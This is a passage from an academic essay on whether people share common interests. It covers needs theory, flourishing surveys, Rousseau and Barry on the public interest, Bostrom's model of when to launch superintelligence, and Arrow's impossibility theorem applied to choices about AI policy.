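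Some philosophers think that human rights protect universal interests. They build on a theory of rights from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, which holds that a person has a right when one of their interests is a sufficient reason to put other people under a duty. For example, a diner's interest in not being poisoned is enough to oblige a restaurant to clean its kitchen. Wanting a second home may also be in someone's interest, but it doesn't give anyone else a duty to build one.

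Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, rejects the idea that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, partly because oppressed people may adapt their preferences to their circumstances. He counts achievement, understanding, friendship and play as elements of well-being. His *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015) applies the interest theory to human rights, which he defines as rights that people have simply because they are human. He grounds them in universal interests together with the equal dignity of every person. An interest produces a right only if the matching duty is feasible and not too burdensome. For example, a patient with failing kidneys has a grave interest in a new kidney but no right to a healthy stranger's, because a duty to give one up would be too burdensome.

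A list of rights is an unreliable guide to universal interests. Raz pointed out that a journalist's right to protect a source matters mainly because the public benefits from a free press, and much less because the journalist benefits. He also came to doubt that being human is a sufficient basis for human rights, and described them instead as rights whose violation can justify outside interference in a state.

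### What surveys in many countries can show

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener looked for universal needs in Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries, collected between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. For example, people said whether they had lacked money for food in the past year and whether they had someone to count on in an emergency. Tay and Diener compared these answers with how people rated their lives overall and with the good and bad feelings they reported.

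Across world regions, people whose needs were better met reported higher well-being, even after Tay and Diener accounted for household income. Food and shelter were most strongly linked to how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most strongly linked to good feelings. The results partly fitted the theory of Abraham Maslow, the American psychologist who ranked needs from food up to self-realisation and thought people generally have to satisfy the lower ones first. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was largely correct, because the needs he proposed are linked to happiness worldwide. But people could report good relationships and self-realisation even when they were short of food or safety.

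The Global Flourishing Study is newer and follows the same people over several years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported its first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Participants answered twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security on a scale from 0 to 10. Country averages ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because translation and habits of answering differ between countries, so the patterns within each country are more informative.

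A few of those patterns appeared everywhere. Adults who remembered abuse in childhood reported lower flourishing in every country where interviewers asked about it (they did not ask in Israel), by about a third of a point on average. People who had felt like outsiders growing up also did worse. Other patterns varied a lot. In the United States, people with jobs scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people, but in Kenya the gap was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries but lower in India and Tanzania.

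Something can go with flourishing everywhere without being a universal interest, as another of the study's results shows. In all 22 countries, people who often attended religious services reported higher flourishing than people who never did, though the gap ranged from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to a doubtful 0.15 in India. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that a convinced atheist has an interest in going to church. Worshippers may benefit from company and a sense of purpose, which an atheist could get elsewhere, or people who are already doing well may be more likely to attend. The study also found that people who had suffered abuse as children volunteered more as adults, but this doesn't mean that abuse is good for children.

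Averages also allow exceptions. Suppose that in every country 90% of people are happier with close friends and 10% are happier alone. Surveys would find a link between friendship and happiness everywhere, but not everyone would have an interest in close friends.

The surveys are a better test of claims about needs. Those claims would have been weakened if hungry and frightened people in many regions had rated their lives as highly as their neighbours did, but Tay and Diener did not find this. Their results also count against the idea that respect and autonomy matter only to rich Westerners.

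The Global Flourishing Study probably misses many of the people whose needs are most pressing. Its first wave included no low-income countries. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that mainland China has since joined, bringing the total to 207,919 participants, but only 53.6% of them took part in the third wave. People who dropped out between the first two waves were more often unemployed and had less schooling than those who stayed.

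### Too thin or too rich

In *A Theory of Human Need*, her review of Doyal and Gough's book, the British philosopher Kate Soper (1993) raises a familiar objection to lists of needs. She observes that hardly anyone will deny that people need whatever is essential to life and to the good. But a government cannot work out from this what to provide. Once a theorist goes into detail, critics can reply that the details come from one culture. She imagines Aristotle filling in his own account, with good meat, wine and leisure for the male citizen and something else for women and slaves. Feminist writers have made a similar complaint about much later talk of "Man".

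Doyal and Gough designed their intermediate needs to escape this dilemma, and Soper credits them with addressing it directly. They largely succeed for the needs closest to physical health. The dust in an unventilated mine damages lungs whatever the miners believe, so a rule requiring ventilation doesn't impose a foreign ideal on them. The rule isn't empty either, since it costs the owners money and they may well fight it.

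The distinction between needs and satisfiers also helps assess the claim that people flourish only when they work for a living. Tasioulas thinks that active engagement in valuable pursuits is central to well-being, and that in modern societies work is one of the main ways people find it. If AI eliminates jobs on a large scale, he argues, a basic income will hardly be enough unless art, friendship, play or religion can replace what people got from their work. On this view, the universal interest is in taking an active part in something worthwhile, and a paid job is one way to satisfy it. The gap between the American and Kenyan figures fits this idea, although "unemployed" may also mean different things in the two countries.

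The theory is easier to dispute where it sets higher standards. Des Gasper, a development scholar, accused Doyal and Gough of "over-reach", because they begin with avoiding serious harm and end up defending critical autonomy and the best attainable health. He also accused them of "parsimony", because they leave out parts of life, such as sex and religion, that matter a great deal to many people but that not everyone needs. Gough accepts much of this and adds that Nussbaum is even more open to these criticisms. A community that prizes obedience can agree that its members need food but deny that they need the means to criticise the community. Many liberals accept the reply that each member is a separate person who may one day want to leave, but that reply rests on a moral view about individuals that no medical evidence could establish.

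Doyal and Gough's way of measuring basic needs raises a similar difficulty. They took the country with the best overall record as the standard, which in the late 1980s was Sweden, and suggested Costa Rica as a target for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. Soper objected that not everyone could use energy as extravagantly as Sweden did. Gough answered that nobody can owe people the impossible, so the standard must fall if the planet can't support it. Paul Wetherly, another critic, said that this made needs relative after all, and Gough replied that the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space". Separate targets for middle-income and poor countries seem hard to reconcile with that description, unless they are only stages on the way to a single standard.

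Researchers who measure flourishing face the same objection. *Who gets to define flourishing?* (Willen, Williamson and Walsh, 2025) calls for separating social science from theology in both measurement and policy recommendations. *A Critical Look at Flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2023) calls criticism of the field reasonable but maintains that cultures agree a good deal about what flourishing is. The evidence for such agreement is mixed. *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health* (2025) found no single indicator that a majority of respondents supported.

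That result is weaker evidence against needs theory than it seems, because people can need something without thinking to mention it. Good sleep was among the ten indicators that respondents chose most often, yet it fell short of a majority, although nobody stays healthy for long without sleeping. Levine argues in *Introducing the Capabilities Approach* that if members of a culture dispute an item on Nussbaum's list, they should argue for an alternative, and that both sides are then disagreeing about what is good for human beings. This is a fair answer to the charge that universal claims make no sense across cultures, but it doesn't show that the argument would end in agreement or that the list would stay short.

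### When people need the same thing

Even a perfect list of such interests would not show that people have an interest in the same outcome. Kant illustrated this with a joke about two sixteenth-century rulers, Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who were said to be in harmony because they wanted the same thing, when each wanted Milan for himself. The sociologist Robert MacIver later called interests of the same kind that people hold separately "like interests". People can have like interests without having a common interest, as in the case of the two castaways.

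Suppose a well gives 30 litres of water a day, and two households each need 20 litres to stay healthy. Their interests are alike, but if one household takes its 20 litres, the other gets only 10, and if they share equally, each gets 15 and neither has enough. We can conclude from the list of needs that both households have a claim to the water, but not whether to keep one healthy or let both fall a little short.

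Needs theorists can reply that needs often don't compete like this. When one household vaccinates its children, it makes the neighbours' children safer. Even at the well, knowing what people need rules out giving the water to a hotel for its swimming pool, because the households would lose their health for the sake of the guests' pleasure. If deepening the well would raise its yield to 40 litres at little cost to either household, they have a common interest in deepening it rather than leaving it as it is. Their like interests explain why both would gain, but the common interest also depends on how much water there is and who pays for the digging.

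Doyal and Gough also argue that people have a duty to meet one another's needs. Every society gives its members responsibilities, they say, and it is inconsistent to hold people to these without making sure they have what they need to fulfill them. In a large society most people are strangers to one another, so meeting their needs takes public institutions, such as a welfare state. Gough thinks this reasoning leads to a guarantee that the needs of everyone in the world will be met.

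This would make someone responsible for deepening the well, but the argument covers only people on whom a society places duties. It leaves out newborn babies and any foreigners on whom the society places none. If protection rested only on this argument, it would depend on membership of a group after all. Tasioulas's appeal to equal human dignity covers these people too, but it relies on a moral premise that the argument from duties was supposed to do without.

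### A floor for people who belong to no group

The interest itself, as opposed to the duty to serve it, does not depend on belonging to a state or any other group. A stateless person in a transit camp has no government and perhaps no organisation that speaks for them, but foul water will make them ill just as it would a senator. It would also make Truman's pacifist and his spy ill, whatever they think of the war. A law that leaves people without safe water damages their interests even if every organised group in the country supports it.

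This gives people who are left out of the bargaining a standard to appeal to, which Lowi thought interest-group liberalism denied them. The standard for physical health rests on evidence that anyone can check, but the standard for autonomy is less secure. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to make informed choices in Doyal and Gough's sense, although they can be ill, frightened or lonely like anyone else. A theory that covers every human being has to include their interests even though they lack that ability.

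People also care about things that no list of universal interests covers. Tasioulas denies that human rights could be a complete ethical framework for AI, because AI affects the environment in ways that matter apart from any effect on people, and because values such as mercy and solidarity matter even though nobody has a right to them. Much of ordinary politics also concerns more than basic needs. Two tax plans might both leave every citizen fed, housed, safe and educated, while one made half the population much richer and the other half slightly poorer. We couldn't choose between them by asking whether they meet everyone's basic needs. Finding out whether either plan is in everyone's interest would require comparing what each person gets under the two plans.

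## When one policy is better for everyone

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that well-informed citizens could find policies in everyone's interest if they did not split into factions. In *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he distinguishes the "will of all", which is the sum of what each person wants for themselves, from the "general will", which concerns only the interest that people have in common. He says the general will is what remains after removing the "pluses and minuses" of private wills that cancel out.

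This is obscure, and critics have taken it for anything from empty rhetoric to a theory of a group mind. Brian Barry offered a plainer reading in his essay *The Public Interest* (1964). In his example, an industry has £1 million for pay rises, and its 100,000 workers belong to a hundred unions of equal size. If each union claims the whole sum for its own members, the claims add up to £100 million, or £1,000 per worker. Those incompatible claims are the will of all. A single union representing everybody could ask for only £10 a head. That is nobody's first choice, but it is the most each worker can get if all get the same, so it corresponds to the general will.

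Barry thought that equal shares might win even without a single union. If the hundred leaders had to write proposals on slips of paper, without talking, until a majority agreed, many would probably fall back on an equal split. If they could talk, 51 of them might agree to divide the money among their own members, giving them about £19.60 each and everyone else nothing. Rousseau worried about such factions. Once citizens form them, he wrote, there are only as many votes as there are factions, and if one outweighs all the others, its private will prevails. He preferred to have no factions at all. Failing that, he wanted many of them, as equal as possible, which is close to the remedy Madison proposed 25 years later.

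When a policy affects everyone in the same way, people can disagree about whether it serves them only because some are mistaken about its effects. Barry used this to defend Rousseau's odd-sounding claim that citizens can gain from being outvoted. Suppose that each of 1,000 voters has a 51% chance of being right, whatever the others think, and that they split 510 to 490. By a formula that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, the odds that the majority is right are:

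(0.51 ÷ 0.49)^(510 − 490) ≈ 2.2 to 1

That is a probability of 69%. With 10,000 voters and the same percentage split, it rises to 99.97%. But if each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is probably wrong. The calculation also assumes that voters judge independently, and people who all trust the same newspaper don't. Hatch, in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, finds it difficult to see how any voting procedure could guarantee a vote for the common good. Voting also can't uncover a common interest that doesn't exist. If factory owners and their neighbours have opposite stakes in a law, a large majority may show only that one side has more people.

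### Better than what?

No policy is better for everyone than every conceivable alternative. As Barry pointed out, almost any proposal is worse for me than a £1 tax on every citizen paid to me, and everyone else could say the same of a tax paid to them. Comparing a bad policy with something dreadful, such as a nuclear war, can just as easily make it look good for everyone. A claim about common interests therefore depends heavily on which alternatives are considered.

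Barry's solution was to count only policies that treat everyone affected in the same way. He applied it to a law against assault. Spartan citizens could attack their serfs, the helots, with impunity, so a law that protected both groups might well leave a Spartan worse off. But if the only options are to forbid all attacks or to allow everyone to attack anyone, everyone is better off with the law, because people are too similar in strength and vulnerability for anyone to expect to gain from a free-for-all.

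This gives the answer most people want, but by leaving out the arrangement the Spartans preferred. That is a judgement about fairness, and it doesn't show that the Spartans were wrong about their own interests. In *Brian Michael Barry*, a memoir of the philosopher, Weale (2010) notes that the essay emphasised equality more than Barry's book *Political Argument* did a year later. It is simpler to allow a comparison with any alternative the speaker names. The assault law is then in the common interest compared with a free-for-all but not compared with Sparta's arrangement, and anyone who wants to free the helots will also need an argument from justice.

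### Several interests in one person

A factory owner benefits from a law against pollution as someone who breathes the air, but may lose more from it as a polluter. Barry thought that people already make this kind of distinction in everyday speech when they say that a measure is good for them "as a parent" or "as a businessman". Everyone is also a member of the public, and on his account a policy is in the public interest if it benefits everyone in that capacity. Some people may still have a "net interest" against it, meaning that they lose overall when all their capacities are counted. His own example is a journalist who agrees that forcing reporters to name their sources would make the country safer, but who would lose more from the policy than they would gain from the extra safety.

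This allows Barry to speak of a public interest in large modern states, where few policies affect everyone alike. Rousseau thought his own theory suited only small states with rough economic equality, and humanity as a whole is large and economically unequal. But Barry's approach also means that a policy can be in the public interest and still leave some people worse off, so he accepted that governments have to balance the public interest against special interests. For example, the public would get the cheapest legal services if the state conscripted lawyers and made them work twelve hours a day for subsistence rations, but hardly anyone thinks that is enough to justify doing it.

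Virginia Held objected that Barry gave net interests no role in judging the public interest, although people would actually and justifiably base their claims on them. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) replies by considering many policies together. If each policy benefits everybody as a member of the public, a person who loses by one will probably gain by most of the others, since few people have special interests that conflict with a long and varied list of policies. A series of policies that each benefit only a majority is less reassuring, because the same minority might lose every time. The article adds that if benefits are proportional to the wealth people already have, the inequalities add up instead of balancing out.

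The reply works well for small losses, but it is less convincing when a single policy takes away someone's livelihood, because cheaper goods and cleaner streets may never make up for that. Barry's public interest is therefore a weaker standard than a common interest.

### Four policies for ten people

Imagine a community of one business owner, six workers and three retirees who have to choose between the status quo and three new policies. The numbers are each person's income in thousands of dollars, and we assume the policies affect them in no other way.

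| | The owner | Each of 6 workers | Each of 3 retirees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy A | 30 | 8 | 10 |
| Policy B | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Policy C | 11 | 14 | 12 |

Policies B and C are both in the common interest compared with the status quo, since all ten people gain from either. Policy A serves only the owner, whose income it triples. It costs each worker $2,000 and does nothing for the retirees.

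The choice between B and C involves no common interest, because the owner is $1,000 better off under B while every worker and retiree is better off under C. If the owner campaigns for B by saying, truthfully, that it is better for everyone than what they have now, this steers people away from C, which nine of them would prefer. A claim about the common interest can therefore be accurate and still favour one group, if the speaker chooses what the policy is compared with.

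Whether a change is in the common interest also depends on the starting point. If A were already in force, moving to B would cost the owner $18,000 and moving to C would cost $19,000, so neither change would be in the common interest. Requiring reforms to benefit everybody gives a veto to the people who do best out of present arrangements. Weale reports that Barry made a similar complaint in *Political Argument* about Buchanan and Tullock's preference for voting rules that require more than a simple majority. Such rules tend to entrench the power of people with a stake in the status quo.

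Compensation can overcome the veto. If the community adopted C and each worker paid the owner $3,500, the owner would have $32,000, each worker $10,500 and each retiree $12,000, and everyone would be better off than under A. But the workers might reasonably ask why they should pay the owner to give up an advantage that came at their expense. To answer them, someone would have to decide which starting point is fair, and the incomes in the table aren't enough to decide that.

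### Why harms are easier to agree on

Common interests are easiest to find in avoiding harm. As Doyal and Gough argued, people with very different aims all have to stay alive to pursue them, so they can agree to prevent an epidemic without agreeing on what makes life good. People also don't compete for a larger share of a harm, as they do with benefits. And few people can count on escaping a harm that is hard to confine to one group, such as a large war.

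Even so, people with a common interest in avoiding some harm may not act on it because, as Olson argued, each does better by leaving the effort to others. Weale credits Barry with seeing early on that selfish people could still cooperate if they meet repeatedly and each cooperates only as long as the others do.

People can also agree to prevent a disaster without agreeing on anything to do afterwards, because the aim of survival only specifies what to avoid. They may not even agree on how much to give up to prevent it, including for the worst disasters.

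### Sharing a risk of death

Suppose that an elderly woman has 5 years left to live and a young man has 50. A treatment would add 50 years to either life, but there is a probability p that it kills the patient at once. If both want to maximise the number of years they can expect, they should accept the treatment when:

Woman: (1 − p) × 55 > 5, so p < 91%

Man: (1 − p) × 100 > 50, so p < 50%

Both would like p to be lower, so they share an interest in a safer treatment if it has no other disadvantage for them. But if p is 70%, she should take the treatment and he should refuse it. In an ordinary hospital, each patient decides separately, so this causes no conflict. Their interests conflict only when one decision covers both, as it would if the 50 extra years depended on launching a technology that might kill everyone.

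Now suppose the risk is 40% today and research would reduce it to 30% in four years and 10% in ten. The table shows how many more years each of them can expect to live, depending on when the launch happens.

| Launch | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 50 |
| Now, at 40% risk | 33 | 60 |
| In 4 years, at 30% risk | 39.7 | 71.2 |
| In 10 years, at 10% risk | 5 | 91 |

The man and the woman have a common interest in launching now rather than never, and in waiting four years rather than launching now. They have no common interest in waiting ten years rather than four, because he would gain about 20 years and she would be dead before the launch. They agree that the risk should be lower and that it is worth taking eventually, but they disagree about when.

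### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), treats the development of superintelligence as a choice of this kind. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day as things are. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, people then gain expected years as long as the risk x of universal death satisfies:

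(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

With a gain this large, age hardly affects whether to launch at all. The same calculation gives a limit of 99.6% for someone with 5 years left and 96.4% for someone with 50. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the average person's limit would fall to 33%.

Age matters much more to the timing. In Bostrom's basic model, m₀ is a person's yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the lower rate after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe is p₀ today and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. The wait that gives the most expected years is:

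t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by a fifth every year. For someone who can expect to live 50 more years, the formula gives a wait of just over eight years, by which time the risk is about 8%. For someone who can expect to live only 5 more, it gives a wait of about three months, when the risk is still 47%. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and comfortable.

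He also describes how this could lead to endless delay. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, they may always gain by waiting. By the time they grow old, a new generation with its own reasons to wait may have replaced them. The elderly and the ill would then be an interest group that loses out in a decision about everyone's survival.

Some proposals now under discussion would delay the benefits of advanced AI until after many people have died. *First look* (Axios, 2026) describes an essay that recommends an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence. The essay favors taking perhaps a decade to develop it rather than a single year. Weaker AI systems might still produce some useful medicines in the meantime.

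In many scenarios in Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to develop a system that is ready to launch quickly, then pause for a few months or years before launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have such a system, because researchers can then test it directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses similar considerations. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and later findings have less time to go out of date, but postponing the research leaves people unprotected against earlier dangers. Like the four-year wait in the example, a short pause might be in the common interest compared with an immediate launch. That depends on how quickly the risk would fall, and Bostrom's rates are assumptions.

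Bostrom also warns that a pause could go wrong, for instance by pushing development into secret military programmes or hardening into a permanent ban. Others reject his approach more strongly. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström should, by Bostrom's reasoning, prefer an earlier launch than a student would, other things equal. His opposition is consistent with that reasoning because people's estimates of the risk can matter more than their ages.

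### Attitudes to risk and concern for other people

People of the same age can also have different interests in timing if some are more averse to risk than others. At a risk of 50%, the young man in the example has an even chance of doubling his remaining life or dying at once. Bostrom observes that few people would accept such a bet, and when he allows for this kind of caution, the best waiting times get longer. In one model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction risk a planner should tolerate depends sharply on a standard measure of risk aversion. If the measure is above one, the planner should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up economic growth, but the tolerable risk is much higher at one or below.

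The woman may also have grandchildren whose lives matter to her more than a few extra years of her own. Bostrom replies that younger people love their parents and grandparents too, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out across the population. That may be right for living relatives, but *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out a difference involving later generations. For purely selfish people, their own death and human extinction are equally good reasons to care less about the future. People who care about their descendants have more to fear from extinction than from their own death, because having children is no protection against extinction. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) reached the related conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

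In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. According to a note to the online version, finding the best date all things considered would require including factors that the paper leaves out.

Someone still has to decide what to do when the living disagree. Many rules for public policy give extra weight to people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick have the least to lose. An opposing view is that a life is more or less complete at around seventy, which would give the young a stronger claim and favour a later launch. Bostrom thinks this view is appealing because old people are frail, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients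 aged 80 or over, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But any such weighting is a way to trade one person's interests against another's, and the woman and the man would still want different dates.

### Choosing without knowing your place

One way to get people to agree is to ask what they would choose if they didn't know who they were. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that people should judge policies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims. He thought they would try to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, once basic liberties were secure.

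In the community of ten, Harsanyi's chooser has a 10% chance of being the owner, a 60% chance of being a worker and a 30% chance of being a retiree. The average income is $10,000 under the status quo, $10,800 under A, $11,700 under B and $13,100 under C, so a chooser who cares only about average income would pick C. Rawls's rule ranks B and C equally because the lowest income is $11,000 under both, but a tie-breaker that favours the next-worst-off would also select C. The real owner would still be $1,000 better off under B than under C.

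We don't need the veil to judge a policy that benefits everyone. B is better than the status quo for the owner, the workers and the retirees, so a chooser will prefer it whatever the odds of being each. But a chooser can also favour a policy that harms some people. Harsanyi's chooser prefers A to the status quo because a one-in-ten chance of $30,000 outweighs a likely loss of $2,000. Rawls's chooser rejects A because it would make the real workers, who are most of the community, poorer.

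The same thing happens in the case of the shared risk. If the only options are to launch now or in ten years, a chooser with an equal chance of being the woman or the man can expect 46.5 years from launching now and 48 from waiting, so Harsanyi's chooser waits. Rawls designed his rule for social institutions, but a chooser who applies it to years of life launches now, because the worse-off person then gets 33 years instead of 5. Everyone behind the veil would agree on a decision, but which decision depends on the rule they use. Either way, one of the two real people would do better under the other decision.

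*Realizing the public interest* quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann's definition of the public interest as "what men would choose if they saw clearly". Someone who rejects a vaccine because of a false rumour would discover their own interest by seeing clearly. The veil, by contrast, hides true things that people know, such as their age or job. So the veil finds a common interest where one exists, but otherwise constructs an agreement between imaginary people.

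Barry also criticised reasoning of this kind. In the 1964 essay he contrasted Rousseau with the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who asked only whether people would accept a policy if they were in another person's position. Barry thought Rousseau's test more demanding, because citizens have to live under the laws they vote for. Later he argued that Rawls was wrong to infer what is good for everyone together from what is good for each person separately. As Weale explains, it may be better to be rich than poor in a poor society, but a society where everyone is rich also has more noise and uses up more resources. People behind the veil who thought only about their own shares could overlook this.

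Still, people sometimes really don't know how a choice will affect them. Before a fire, no homeowner on a street knows whose house will burn, so all of them may gain from insurance, even though most will pay for years and never make a claim. Buchanan and Tullock's argument about voting rules relies on the same kind of uncertainty. Workers who can't tell whose jobs AI will replace may also share an interest in a scheme that supports whoever loses theirs. Agreement in these cases reflects the interests people actually have when they decide. The elderly woman, however, already knows roughly how long she has left. She may accept the ten-year wait as fair if told she would have chosen it without that knowledge, but she will still die before the launch.

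## Combining everyone's interests into one ranking

The elderly woman and the young man want different launch dates, but someone could add up the years they can both expect to live and pick the date with the largest total. The total is 55 years if nobody ever launches, 93 if they launch now, 110.9 if they wait four years and 96 if they wait ten, so waiting four years is best by this measure. A total like this is the simplest aggregate interest. It can rank policies even when some people lose, and in principle it would work for eight billion people as well as for two, if someone could find the numbers and justify adding them.

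Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, deny that humanity has a coherent objective for an AI to serve. Much of their evidence is historical. Wars, colonialism and pollution have enriched some groups at the expense of others, and nuclear deterrence has held because each side fears the other, not because they share a plan. They imagine AI systems that enrich the top 0.01% while deepening poverty elsewhere, and think whether this is good depends entirely on whose welfare we consider. In their view, AI will mostly turn old conflicts into crises faster than institutions can adapt.

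They concede that humanity has a common objective, which is to persist, but they call it a "negative constraint" that gives no guidance about trade-offs.

The history shows that people's interests conflict, but nobody who adds interests up denies this, since there would be little need to add them if they never conflicted. Sornette and colleagues therefore need their other argument, that a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow rules out any coherent, fair and non-dictatorial definition of a society's best interest.

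### Three blocs and three policies

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, generalises a puzzle Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three equally large blocs of voters rank three policies: a pause in AI development, licences for a few supervised firms, and open development by anyone.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1, which fears a catastrophe | Pause | Licences | Open |
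| Bloc 2, which wants new medicines soon | Licences | Open | Pause |
| Bloc 3, which fears powerful firms | Open | Pause | Licences |

Each ranking makes sense. Bloc 3, for example, wants everyone to have the technology, but would rather nobody had it than a few firms.

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer a pause to licences. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer licences to open development. Blocs 2 and 3 prefer open development to a pause. Whichever policy is in force, two thirds of the voters would rather have one of the others. The order of voting then decides the result. If the first vote is between a pause and licences, the pause wins, then loses to open development. If the first vote is between licences and open development, licences win, then lose to the pause.

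Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his five conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
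- Weak Pareto: if every person strictly prefers one alternative to another, the social ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: as long as everyone's ranking of two alternatives stays the same, the social ranking of those two stays the same, however people's views of other alternatives change.

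The theorem is that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people greater than one. Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the three blocs show.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Unanimous preferences still settle some comparisons, because respecting them is one of the conditions, weak Pareto. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, open development with all safety testing banned, and every voter ranks it last. Any method that satisfies weak Pareto will rank it below the other three, and so will majority voting, despite the cycle among those three. The shared aim of humanity's persistence can rule out some policies in the same way. But a single person who wanted humanity to end would break the unanimity, and real policies differ in much more than whether humanity survives.

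Some decisions also don't need a method that can handle every possible combination of rankings. The cycle arises because Bloc 3 cares about who controls AI, while the other two care about how tightly governments restrict it. If Bloc 3 also judged the policies by their strictness, it would rank licences second, and licences would beat each alternative by two blocs to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a ranking when the number of voters is odd and everyone has a favourite point on one common scale, liking options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern, according to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

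This is less reassuring when people are dividing up the gains from AI. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) notes that majority voting is thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake and each wants only a bigger slice. With three people, any two can outvote the third and take that person's share, and the loser can then offer one of them a better deal.

A more basic limit is that Arrow's framework uses only rankings. Voters can report that they prefer a pause to licences, but not by how much, and nobody may weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two transfers of money. In one, a very rich Peter gives up a little money so that a destitute Paul can eat. In the other, Peter is poor, and his money helps a rich Paul buy another Bugatti. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both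 cases, so their rankings are identical.

Arrow deliberately left out comparisons of welfare between people. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins had persuaded many of his colleagues that such comparisons had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen thinks this goes too far, because we can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't measure anyone's welfare exactly. Sen also showed that a method allowed to use such comparisons can produce a consistent social ranking that satisfies all of Arrow's requirements.

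To see why, suppose we could score each policy by how well off it would leave the members of each bloc.

| | Pause | Licences | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Bloc 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Bloc 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 20 | 16 |

The blocs rank the policies as before, but licences have the highest total, followed by the pause and then open development. Ranking the policies by the worst-off bloc's score would give the same order, since the lowest scores are 3, 2 and 0.

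Now suppose that a point on Bloc 3's scale stands for twice as much welfare as a point on the others. Its scores become 10, 6 and 20, the totals become 22, 23 and 26, and open development wins. So we need to know how the scales compare, as well as how strongly each bloc feels on its own scale. Sen proved more generally that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility if nobody can compare one person's with another's. But knowing who is worse off than whom can be enough, even without knowing by how much.

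Anyone comparing people's interests still has to decide what to compare. Sen is wary of relying on pleasure or satisfied desires, because people adapt to deprivation, and he prefers to compare capabilities. Evidence on basic needs helps with these comparisons, since we can tell that a starving child is worse off than a well-fed one without knowing what either child thinks or feels.

Sornette and colleagues accept some claims that could support such comparisons. They say that suffering rests on biology that all humans share, not on convention, and that aggregate human welfare has risen over time, though AI could reverse the rise. But nobody can say whether aggregate welfare has risen or fallen without some way of combining different people's welfare, which they take Arrow to have ruled out. Their argument does show that nobody can derive a collective interest from people's rankings alone without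 giving up one of Arrow's conditions. Avoiding that trade-off requires comparisons of welfare that other people may dispute.

Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when we can compare both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose, the feasible rules for combining their interests have to ignore a range of facts about distribution.

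### Harsanyi's weighted sum

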